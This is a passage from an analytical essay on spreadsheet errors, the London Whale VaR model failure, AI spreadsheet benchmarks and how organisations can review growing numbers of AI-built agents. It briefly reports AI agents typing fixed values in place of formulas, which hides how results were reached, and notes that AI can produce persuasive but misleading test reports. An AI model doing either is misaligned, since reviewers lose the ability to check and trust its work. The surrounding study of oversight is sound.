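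Spreadsheets also give builders little warning of errors, because a faulty formula usually produces a number, just as a correct one does. Many builders check their work by asking whether the results look reasonable, which Panko calls a "whiskey cure", after the popular but useless remedy for a cold. They take any error they find this way as evidence that they are good at finding errors, and conclude that the spreadsheet has none if they don't find any. Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong cell to look at.

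Apparent overconfidence may sometimes be a sensible tolerance for small errors. Many of the builders Powell and colleagues interviewed were not surprised to hear about possible mistakes. Some knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but considered the answer close enough, and others no longer used the result. Tolerance for small errors can't explain the students' confidence, because their task had a right answer. A builder who accepts a small error also may not be around when a colleague later uses the spreadsheet for something more important.

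The builders most often said that time pressure kept them from building better spreadsheets. An easier tool does not relieve that pressure if managers respond by expecting the work sooner.

### Two public failures

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a study called "Growth in a Time of Debt". They reported that in advanced economies since the Second World War, growth averaged -0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, against roughly 3% to 4% at lower debt levels. Politicians who wanted to cut government spending cited the result, including the US congressman Paul Ryan and the European commissioner Olli Rehn.

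Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figures for a class and couldn't. He asked for the original spreadsheet, and Reinhart sent it. A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, which left out five of the 20 countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In April 2013 Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a corrected average of 2.2%.

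The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the difference arose because Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early years of data and given each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the 90% threshold. A single bad year in New Zealand therefore counted as much as 19 years in Britain. They admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting and pointed out that growth was still lower at high levels of debt.

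The faulty formula was an ordinary mistake, made by some of the best-known economists in the world. It survived for three years because the result was plausible and few people had seen the spreadsheet. Someone else found it soon after getting the file. The discovery also led readers to the choices about data and weighting, which mattered more than the formula and which no checking program would have flagged.

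The second case could have happened even if every formula had been right. In autumn 2020, commercial laboratories in England sent COVID-19 test results to Public Health England as plain text files. An automated process at the agency loaded them into Excel templates and passed the data on for use in national statistics and contact tracing. The BBC reported that the agency's developers had chosen Excel's old XLS format, which holds only 65,536 rows per sheet, while the newer format holds more than a million.

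Each test result took up several rows, so a template had room for only about 1,400 cases. When infections rose that autumn, the files outgrew the templates, and the process dropped the extra cases without stopping. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 positive cases went missing from the daily figures. Those people had received their results, but contact tracers did not learn of the cases in time to warn others they might have infected. After discovering the problem, the agency split the data into smaller files.

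The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later compared areas with many missing cases to areas with few, and estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. Their estimate assumes the missing cases were spread across areas more or less by chance, but even a fraction of that toll would make this one of the most harmful spreadsheet failures on record.

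An audit that counted faulty formulas would have missed this problem, because the fault was in how two systems fitted together. Developers built the process, so programming skill did not prevent the problem. A simple test would have prevented it, such as comparing the number of cases in the incoming files with the number in the output. The process also ran unattended, as many AI agents do, so nobody was looking at the data when it first went wrong.

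### How well AI builds spreadsheets

AI can now write the formulas, but it did so badly in a 2023 test. In *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023), Simon Thorne gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a version of the wall task. The correct bid for a granite wall was £1,934.40. ChatGPT's formula multiplied the cost of the stone by the number of workers and days and left out the hourly wage, which gives a bid of £11,232. After Thorne explained how to calculate the wages, ChatGPT got them right on their own, but its next formula for the whole bid gives £449,280.

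AI models have improved quickly since then. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 tasks from online Excel forums. Working in Excel, GPT-4o scored 18.4%, while Microsoft's Copilot Agent Mode scored 57.7% in 2025. Researchers have since moved to harder tests, so the 2026 scores are lower even though the models are better.

The best of eight models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) completed 34.89% of 321 business tasks, whose workbooks averaged almost 12 sheets. Accuracy on debugging (finding and repairing faults) was as low as 12%. That is worrying because testing is what separated professional software from spreadsheets. Models most often failed because they did not inspect the workbook thoroughly enough or changed the wrong cells.

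*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 configurations of AI models, current as of September 2026, on 70 questions that professionals had written about workbooks and data files. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a complete answer most often, in 38.3% of attempts, 28 percentage points above the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median was 19.3%. In one failed attempt, a model left three tenancies out of a list because they qualified only through break clauses on another sheet. Omissions were also the most common error when people did the wall task.

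These percentages understate the models' accuracy. The professionals deliberately chose tasks on which AI had failed them, and an answer had to meet every criterion, about 11 on average, to count as complete. By the same arithmetic as for formulas, a model that failed 8% of the criteria at random would give a complete answer only about 40% of the time.

Building a workbook from scratch is harder still. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 financial modelling tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person about 33 hours. The best agent passed 16% of them. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and meet nearly all of more than 100 standards for clarity and layout, some as minor as aligning numbers to the right. But the agents also got the numbers wrong, with accuracy below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or above. Most of the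 numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgment. For example, one agent's workbook paid staff a full month's salary twice a month.

Someone who glanced at the result would probably notice a doubled payroll, but other errors are harder to see. In one task, the agent has to value a company as of 20 July 2027. Excel's standard function for this would give the value on 31 December 2026, and an agent that didn't adjust for the 201 days between the two dates would still produce a believable figure.

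AI also changes how the builder checks the work. Panko cites research in which people solving mathematical problems often paused to check their latest calculations, even when they didn't suspect a mistake, and caught many errors that way. Someone who asks an agent for a finished spreadsheet has no calculations of their own to check along the way and has to review the whole spreadsheet at the end.

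The agent may also leave little to review. *MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of the financial modelling test, found that the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT tended to type in fixed values instead of formulas. Such a spreadsheet may be correct at first, but it won't update when its inputs change, and a reviewer can't see how the agent arrived at the numbers.

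## The London Whale: which barriers failed at JPMorgan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded by its staff in London. One of the traders, Bruno Iksil, was nicknamed the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move the market. Most of the bank's formal controls on its traders and models failed, although many accounts blame the loss on a faulty spreadsheet formula that had made the portfolio look safer than it was.

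The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report based on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. It draws heavily on an earlier report by JPMorgan's own task force, led by a senior executive. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's report an "inside job" because it was so gentle with the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. That leniency is a reason to distrust the report's conclusions about senior management, but its findings about the risk model embarrassed the bank, and the Senate investigators relied on them.

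### The portfolio and its limits

The portfolio of credit derivatives belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. A credit derivative works much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer of protection pays regular premiums to the seller, who covers the loss if the company defaults. JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge, which should make money when the bank's loans lost money. According to the hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. These figures are net notional values, or roughly the amount of debt covered after subtracting protection sold from protection bought.

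JPMorgan limited the risk its traders could take partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. The bank used one day and about 95%, so losses should exceed the VaR on about five trading days in 100. A federal examiner told the Senate subcommittee that the bank calculated VaR by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days.

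The CIO's limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. A unit that went over its limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately, unless everyone responsible for the limit agreed to a one-off exception.

### Who asked for a new model

In 2011 the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The simplest way is to sell risky positions. In December Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the CIO's credit trading, sent a different plan to Ina Drew, the head of the office. He proposed a $13 billion reduction, with $7 billion coming from changes to the risk models and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio.

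Martin-Artajo had already asked Patrick Hagan, the CIO's senior quantitative analyst, for a new VaR model. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics and had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, but had never designed a VaR model. He built this one in about two months by adapting a similar model he was already working on, and told investigators he felt rushed. A central group in the risk division normally developed or oversaw such models. The bank conceded that it was somewhat unusual for a unit's own employee to design its risk model, but said this did not violate any policy.

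There were also good reasons to want a new model. At a 95% confidence level, losses should exceed the VaR 12 or 13 times a year, and Hagan said the bank had had no such days in the previous year. If each day were independent, the chance of that over 250 trading days would be 0.95^250, or about three in a million. Bad days tend to cluster, so a calm year may have few of them, and this calculation overstates the evidence. But the lack of such days still supports the traders' complaint that the old figures were too high.

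Hagan told investigators that he never fully understood the old model and so did not know exactly why his own produced lower figures. In his written description of the method, he had predicted higher ones.

### Four days over the limit

On 9 January 2012 the CIO's VaR was $88 million and the bank's was $123 million, both just below their limits. Keith Stephan, a CIO risk officer in London who had designed the existing model, traced the rise mainly to new purchases of protection. Martin-Artajo disputed this, replying that Hagan's model gave a VaR of about $70 million and that he hoped to get it approved soon.

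A week later both figures went over their limits, and the bank's stayed there for four days. Each breach of the bank's limit triggered a notice to Dimon and the other top executives. Irvin Goldman had just become the CIO's chief risk officer and had never held a risk management job at the bank before. He told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the traders were offsetting some positions but the most important remedy was the new model, which would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%.

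On 23 January the group that monitored the limits asked Dimon and Hogan to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when it expected the new model to be in use. Both replied, "I approve." Dimon later said he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk staff. Drew approved a temporary limit of $105 million for the CIO.

The bank could have enforced the original limit instead. Hogan's deputy, Ashley Bacon, told the Senate subcommittee that the bank sometimes did tell people to get back under a limit. This time it gave the CIO a higher temporary limit, and the CIO exceeded that too within four days. Meanwhile, the portfolio lost more than $75 million over the last nine days of January, and Iksil wrote that it had begun to lose money "in an uncontrollable way".

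### Approval on 30 January

The bank's rules required its Model Review Group, part of the risk division, to approve every VaR model. On the day the bank raised its limit, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the teams that checked models. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook problems.

In a draft review listed in the hearing record, the reviewers warned that the CIO calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which they called "error prone". They told the CIO to re-examine the quality of its data. They also wanted it to automate the calculation, and asked for plans and completion dates. Nobody set the dates, and the CIO never completed the plans.

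The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and examined any differences before switching. The task force found that the reviewers also skipped this step and did not compare the two models' results. They did only a little back-testing (comparing a model's estimates for past days with the losses that followed) because the CIO lacked the data for more. On 27 January, staff agreed by email that if that month's tests looked all right, the CIO should start using the model before the review was complete.

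A basic comparison of the models would have taken almost no work, because Stephan had already estimated that the new one would put the CIO's VaR at about $76 million, while the old one gave more than $115 million. He told Goldman that this reduction would end the CIO's "limit issues", and neither seems to have tried to explain the gap.

The reviewers approved the model on 30 January, and the bank applied it to the figures for 27 January. The CIO's reported VaR for that day was $66 million, while the old model gave $132 million. The bank's total was $108 million, down $53 million from the day before according to its daily report, so the previous total must have been about $161 million, well above even the temporary limit.

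Hagan didn't know any of this. When investigators told him a year later that his model had halved the reported risk on its first day, he said "wow" and called the change very significant.

People outside the bank had little chance of noticing the change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, received copies of emails about it and asked no questions. Investors did not hear of it until May. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* notes that the bank's April results gave the CIO's VaR for the first quarter as $67 million without mentioning a new method. Comparing that figure with the one from a year earlier would not have revealed the change, because the earlier figure was $60 million under either method, probably because the credit portfolio was still small in early 2011.

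### A new model with the old limit

How strict a VaR limit is depends on the model that measures the VaR. On 27 January the CIO was at 139% of its normal limit by the old measure ($132 million against $95 million). If the new model halved every figure, an equally strict limit would have been $47.5 million, and the CIO would still have been at 139% of it. Staff recommended lowering the limit to $70 million, but the bank left it at $95 million. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". The CIO was already reviewing all its limits and had not finished by the end of March.

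The CIO's VaR was $29 million below its $95 million limit, but would have been only $4 million below a limit of $70 million. Stephan had estimated that each additional billion dollars of one credit index added about $1 million of VaR under the old model. At that rate, the CIO could have bought another $29 billion of the index before reaching its limit, or roughly twice that if the new model also halved the VaR added by new purchases.

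The traders used the room that the new model gave them under the VaR limit. In March Iksil wrote that the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had kept the portfolio from taking as much risk as he wanted in January. By the end of March its net notional value had reached $157 billion, three times the figure at the end of 2011. The CIO never exceeded its VaR limit under the new model, but under the old one it would have been over that limit continuously from mid-January and over the whole bank's limit at times in each month from February to May.

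MSCI, a company that sells risk models, suggested that the new model may have created bad incentives, because the CIO increased its risk in a way the model didn't capture. Traders who must stay under a risk limit have a reason to prefer positions whose risk the model understates, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### Running the model by hand

Hagan had to run the model as well as build it. He told the Senate subcommittee that he never received enough money for a database to feed in the trading data automatically. Instead, he typed data into several spreadsheets every trading day, often for hours. He said the volume of data entry and faults in how the spreadsheets combined the data produced VaR errors that he did not notice until April or May.

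The task force found frequent changes to formulas and code, and too few checks on the data. The model also contained a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved. In April, Stephan found that a problem with the market data had made the CIO's VaR about $10 million too low for five business days.

This manual work is the clearest example of incidental friction in the case, and it protected nobody. Hagan did the tedious copying, while the traders taking the risks only needed a number at the end of the day. The copying did not slow their buying, but it gave Hagan more chances to make a mistake.

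In May 2012 the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one. In the third quarter it introduced another, which reduced the bank's total VaR by about 20%. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), the bank used at least four models for these positions between the start of 2012 and April 2013. The Senate investigators saw a pattern of lowering reported risk by changing models. But a better model can also give a lower figure, so a decrease proves little until someone has explained it.

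### The formula error

After the bank withdrew Hagan's model, its staff found a mistake in how the model calculated changes in two inputs, the hazard rate (how likely a borrower is to default in the near future) and correlation (how strongly defaults tend to occur together).

The model was supposed to divide each change by the average of the old and new values:

(new - old) / ((new + old) / 2)

According to the task force, the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

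(new - old) / (new + old)

Suppose a rate rises from 10 to 12. The change is 2 and the average is 11, so the correct result is 2/11, or 18.2%. The spreadsheet divides by the sum, 22, and gives 2/22, or 9.1%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the faulty formula halves every change.

The VaR estimate depended on how far these inputs had moved in the past. The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility in the model and lowered the VaR. For a simple portfolio, halving every past movement also halves the simulated losses, including the average of the worst ones. Some of the CIO's derivatives did not respond in proportion to such movements, so its VaR could have fallen by more or less than half.

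This formula alone could explain why the new model cut the CIO's VaR exactly in half on its first day, but it doesn't fully explain later figures. On 6 April the new model gave $68 million and the old one $192 million. Doubling $68 million gives only $136 million, which leaves $56 million of the gap unexplained. Data problems, the unapproved component and real differences between the two methods could all have contributed.

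### Did the spreadsheet cause the loss?

The spreadsheet podcast Dear Analyst calls the mistake "The $6.2B Excel error", but Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) says the bank's report put only part of the blame on a spreadsheet error. Kwak's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) and ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) both point to the copying and pasting.

Without the error, events may well have gone differently. If a correct formula had put the CIO's VaR near $132 million, the new model would not have brought the CIO back under its limit. The traders would have lost their main reason for wanting the model, and the bank would have had to cut the positions or openly raise the limit again.

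But the losses came from what the traders had bought and sold, which VaR only measures. In April the CIO held a net $82.2 billion of one credit index, about 10 to 15 days of the entire market's trading in it, according to an email in the hearing record. Nobody can sell a position of that size in a day without driving the price down. The eventual loss was also more than 30 times the old model's VaR of $192 million, so even a perfect one-day VaR would not have shown how much the bank could lose.

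*JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, on Risk.net, reports that JPMorgan's task force blamed a misguided attempt to reduce risk-weighted assets while staying profitable, and a series of management failures. The traders added positions that were supposed to offset existing ones, which made the portfolio larger and harder to manage. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already described the CIO's judgement and execution as poor.

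The Senate investigators also found that traders hid losses by valuing their positions too favourably, which had nothing to do with Hagan's spreadsheets. On 20 March the portfolio's reported loss for the year was about $275 million, while the "lag" in the reported results was $600 million to $800 million, according to an internal email.

The CIO had also been over a limit on its sensitivity to credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) since mid-January. When someone pointed this out by email in February, the reply was "I have no memory of this limit." In April, OCC staff noted that the CIO had exceeded its $1 billion limit on losses under stress for a second week.

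The clearest warning came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates, with 99% confidence, the worst loss over a year of severe market stress. At the end of February, its estimate for this portfolio was $6.3 billion. That was close to the final loss partly by luck, because the measure describes an extreme case and does not forecast what will happen. Still, the estimate was the right order of magnitude, and it came before the traders made many of their largest purchases.

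A CIO risk manager dismissed that figure, which would have restricted trading, as "garbage". Some doubt was reasonable, because the figure was two to three times higher than the CIO had seen before. Yet nobody had challenged the new VaR model's result a few weeks earlier, when it halved another measure of the same portfolio's risk and allowed more trading. When staff scrutinise results this unevenly, an error that lowers the reported risk is likely to last much longer than one that raises it.

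### Incidental and designed barriers

Most of the barriers that might have stopped the traders were deliberate controls.

| Barrier | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to build a VaR model | Incidental | The CIO already employed a mathematician |
| Hours of manual data entry | Incidental | It slowed Hagan and introduced errors |
| Lack of historical data | Incidental | It prevented thorough back-testing |
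| VaR limits | Designed | Executives raised them, then kept the CIO's old limit for the new model |
| Model review | Designed | Reviewers approved the model with known problems |
| Parallel run | Designed | The bank skipped it |
| Other risk limits and measures | Designed | CIO staff ignored or disputed them |
| Federal supervision | Designed | The OCC saw the emails and asked nothing |

The lack of data and the manual work made the model harder to check or run properly. A cheap, automatic link to the trading data would have removed some of this friction and made the VaR more accurate. Building the model also required skill, which was a barrier in principle, but the CIO had overcome it by employing Hagan. His mathematical ability did not protect the bank from a simple mistake in a formula.

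Designed controls had some value, even though all of those in the table failed. The VaR limit restrained the traders for a while. In his notes, Iksil gave it as one reason he could not take as much risk in January as he wanted, and the growth to $157 billion came after it no longer held him back. The limit lost its effect when executives made an exception and then let the CIO replace the measure behind it.

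### What could have stopped the traders

A parallel run would have been the simplest protection. A three-month run would have kept the old model in force until the end of April, with the CIO over its limit the whole time. Someone would also have had to explain why the new figures were so much lower, and looking into that would have led fairly directly to the formula that halved its inputs. The OCC told the Senate subcommittee that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk.

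Independence mattered because nearly everyone who handled the model had an interest in a low risk estimate or worked beside people who did. Martin-Artajo commissioned the model, and Hagan built and ran it. Stephan worked in risk management, but he was inside the CIO, his name was on the new model's documentation, and he promoted it as the answer to the breach. The Model Review Group identified the spreadsheet problem but still approved the model, so being outside the CIO was not enough to make the group an effective check.

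The reviewers and risk managers also needed the power to refuse and a reason to use it. Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, told investigators that his job was to describe risks and that enforcing the limits was up to Drew. According to the task force, some CIO risk managers did not feel able to ask hard questions. The Senate investigators doubted that filling the chief risk officer's post earlier or holding more committee meetings would have prevented the strategy, because risk managers had no role in approving trades.

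The bank's later reforms fit this reading. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists changes to how the bank governs its models and to how the CIO reports and controls its business. A committee of the board asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and on how managers respond when a unit exceeds a significant limit. It also wanted management to understand what the board expected of risk staff, including independence. The board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million.

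The difficulty of building a risk model may still protect a bank in other cases. The traders could replace an inconvenient model because they had a mathematician working for them. A desk without one would have had to ask the central modelling group, which might have refused or asked why the desk wanted lower figures. If software lets any desk build a plausible model of its own, that protection disappears. An investigation of a single loss can't show how often the protection had worked before.

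## Selection: how many systems are built and how many can be reviewed

The model that JPMorgan's reviewers approved had taken about two months to build. When any employee can build an agent in an afternoon, reviewers have far more systems to check. The difficulty of building systems may once have protected people simply by leaving reviewers enough time to check each one.

### What a request had to show

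In *Improving Systems Productivity*, Brewer (1979) expected the backlog at IT departments to grow as more people began using computers. Because of this backlog, somebody had to choose between requests. *Evaluation of Eight Project Selection Methods*, by Huizingh and Vrolijk, discusses methods that include cost-benefit analysis, scoring and steering committees. A steering committee is a group of senior managers whose most basic job, according to Knutson (1994) in *The Top Management Project Steering Committee*, is to weigh the merits of projects and judge how well they fit the corporation's strategic goals. So a request had to promise more than it cost and suit what senior managers wanted. Huizingh and Vrolijk also list risk analysis, but in project selection this usually concerns the risk that a project will run late or fail to pay off, not the harm a finished system might do to a customer.

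Often someone also had to persuade a developer. At APEX, the manufacturer that Rockart and Flannery studied, one project leader had criteria for which programs belonged on the timesharing system, and tried to talk users out of the others by pointing to the cost, not to any danger. But if a user insisted, as many did, the leader would "implement just about anything". This leader's team existed to help users, and programmers with a long backlog may have refused more often.

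In a pandemic-era survey of 1,002 business and IT decision-makers, reported by CIO Dive, six in ten leaders said they had cancelled a digital project because they couldn't get the data it needed. Appian, which commissioned the survey, sells low-code tools and had an interest in showing that conventional development was hard. If the figure is roughly right, lack of data stopped many projects, regardless of how risky they were.

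The effort of writing a business case also showed its readers that the manager at least cared about the project. That effort might have taken a week, but an AI model can now write a convincing case for any project in minutes. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes the same change in academic publishing, where a polished paper used to signal months of work. AI has ended that connection, and Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

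### Twenty reviewer-days a month

Suppose an organisation has one full-time reviewer, who works 20 eight-hour days a month. If staff build 10 new systems a month, the reviewer can spend two days on each. If they build 200, the reviewer can spend 48 minutes on each. The auditors who checked 50 working spreadsheets spent an average of 3.25 hours on each and probably still missed errors.

The organisation can keep the two-day review and let a queue form. Reviewers finish 10 systems a month, and the queue grows by 190. After a year 2,280 systems are waiting, and the last of them will wait 19 years. Few builders would accept that, so the organisation will either shorten the reviews or leave most systems unreviewed. Giving every system a two-day review would take 400 reviewer-days a month, or 20 full-time reviewers.

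A rough calculation shows how much each choice loses. Suppose 5% of systems have a serious fault, so 10 out of 200 are faulty. Suppose also that a two-day review finds 80% of these faults, and that each hour of review has the same chance of finding a remaining fault. A 48-minute review then finds about 8% of them.

| How reviewers spend the 20 days | Faulty systems found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Two days each on 10 systems chosen at random | 0.4 |
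| 48 minutes each on all 200 systems | 0.8 |
| Two days each on the 10 systems that look riskiest, if half of the faulty ones are among them | 4 |

When staff built only 10 systems a month, reviewers missed an average of 0.1 faulty systems. Now they miss more than nine with either of the first two methods, and six even with a good method for picking out risky systems.

Short reviews come out ahead of random ones here only because the calculation leaves out the time a reviewer needs to learn what a system does. If that takes half an hour, a 48-minute review has 18 minutes left and the total falls to about 0.3. Choosing the right systems makes a much larger difference than either adjustment.

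### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened when a mid-sized software company's output grew beyond what its reviewers could handle. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they become part of it.

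The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had other causes, and the researchers cautiously estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

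The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

All three results of the 20-day calculation followed. A queue formed first. Among changes that a reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

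The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the capacity for detailed review hardly grew, although some reviewers may have read a change carefully and approved it without commenting.

The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the total number of changes had also tripled, roughly nine times as many as before had no human reviewer. The overall delay eventually shrank, but only because the company let more changes bypass the slow queue.

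Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against the idea that losing human review quickly leads to disaster. Perhaps the human reviewers had been catching few serious faults, or the AI reviewers were catching them instead.

But someone has to notice a fault before the change can be reverted, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, but the data can't show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Even with a steady share of changes reverted, more changes mean more reverts in total, and reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

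### More code, but few more releases

Later stages of the work may still limit what reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use would have been less common.

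Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The releases figure excludes any effect of agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves.

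Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. An elasticity this far below one means extra code adds little to finished software unless people also do more of the later work.

Users then make their own selection. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than 10 ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether easier building drew in weaker projects, as the threshold model predicts, or whether there are too many apps for people to discover. In either case, a faulty app harms few people if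 few install it.

The later stages are less reassuring as a safety control because they may only delay releases, and the study did not measure whether the releases that got through were safer. Many people also want to remove these stages. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's advice to move staff towards the end of the process, and suggests using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. That is sensible if an approval is a formality, but some approvals may be a system's last check.

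Both studies are about programmers, whose tools already include a review step and an easy way to undo a change. A sales manager who builds an agent in ChatGPT can publish it without either. The agent also doesn't need to attract users, because it can run on a trigger and email customers who never chose to install it. Demirer and colleagues' data exclude software that companies build for internal use, a category that includes most such agents.

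One result from He and colleagues is more relevant to office staff. The output of the 42 managers in their study rose by about 86% when they adopted AI, a larger increase than for any group of engineers. This fits the idea that AI lets people who had written little code write more of it, but these managers worked at a software company, with engineers and a review process around them.

### Sorting agents by risk

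When there are too many agents to review thoroughly, the obvious answer is to check most of them lightly and spend more time on the few that could do serious harm. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which code changes may skip human review, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and monitoring which code people no longer read.

In the 20-day example, reviewers could spend a day and a half on each of the 10 riskiest agents. That would leave five days for the other 190, or about 13 minutes each, which is long enough to confirm that an agent has an owner and look through its connectors, but not to test how it behaves.

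Builders can make a short review more useful by supplying evidence. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) argues that programmers should submit proof that a change works, such as automated tests, and leave reviewers to consider risk and intent. An agent's builder could likewise submit results from test cases where the agent should refuse to act. But AI can produce a persuasive test report, so the reviewer should choose some of the cases.

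The arrangement depends on who decides which agents are risky. Builders who rate their own agents have a reason to choose the rating that brings the least work. APEX's users rarely called a system "critical", because they would then have been required to document it. Managers also choose labels to win approval. In *Patterns in IS Portfolio Prioritization* (Karhade, 2015), a decision-maker describes managers who needed money to finish old projects and presented them as new ones required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. They expected the label to make approval easy.

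Honest builders can also be wrong, like the students who were so confident in their faulty spreadsheets. If builders' ratings contain no useful information, reviewing the 10 "riskiest" agents finds an average of 0.4 faults instead of 4, the same as reviewing 10 at random. If builders of faulty agents tend to rate them as safe, the review finds even fewer.

It is safer to ask for facts than for a risk rating. Useful facts include whether the agent can send email outside the company, whether it can change or delete records, and whether it runs without anyone watching. The software that hosts the agent can determine many of these from the agent's settings, and can assign a new risk level when the builder adds a connector or shares the agent with more people.

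An agent's permission settings show what it can access, but not how people use its answers. The spreadsheets behind JPMorgan's VaR model sent no emails and placed no trades. Classifying them by permissions alone would have put them in the lowest class, even though the bank used their output to limit how much risk its traders could take. Someone outside the builder's team therefore also has to ask who will rely on the output, and for what.

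Reviewers can test the sorting by checking a random sample of the agents classed as low-risk. If 5% of those agents belong in a higher class, a monthly sample of 10 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and three months of samples have about a 79% chance. At two hours per agent, each sample takes two and a half of the month's 20 working days. The checks would also give builders a reason to answer accurately, if wrong answers have consequences.

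### Limits, charges and expiry dates

An organisation could instead limit how many agents each department may have. This makes the workload predictable, but people tend to find a way round such limits. Rockart and Flannery found that departments at APEX hired outside programmers or trained their own because the professional timesharing team had a tight limit on staff numbers. Under a limit on agents, a department might combine five small agents into one with access to five systems, which is harder to review and can do more damage. Others might build agents with tools that the company doesn't know about.

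Limits can also come too late and be too severe. Rockart and Flannery feared a repeat of what had happened with companies' central computing, where projects multiplied until senior managers decided things were out of control and demanded immediate cuts and strict cost justification. In many cases, this ended worthwhile work. A limit that applies only to high-risk agents, and matches the number reviewers can check properly, would do less harm. It would bring back the queue, but only for agents whose risk justifies the wait.

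Charging departments for each agent would discourage agents that nobody values much, but only if the charge were high. APEX's users knew that their programs cost more to run on the timesharing system and paid willingly, because they valued speed and control. In He and colleagues' study, the company's monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. This shows how much an employer may be willing to spend in return for output, though it doesn't test how well a charge works, because the company had set no spending limit.

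A flat charge also still selects agents by their value rather than their risk. An organisation could avoid this by billing departments for the reviewers' time, so that a dangerous agent costs more than a harmless one. That would help pay for more reviewers, but it would give builders another reason to understate the risk.

Expiry dates stop agents after a set period unless their owners renew them, which deals with agents that outlive their purpose. One member of the support staff at APEX said that people often used the word "prototype" to disguise "a quick and dirty system that ends up lasting years". Users who had paid for a program once were reluctant to pay again to have it rebuilt properly.

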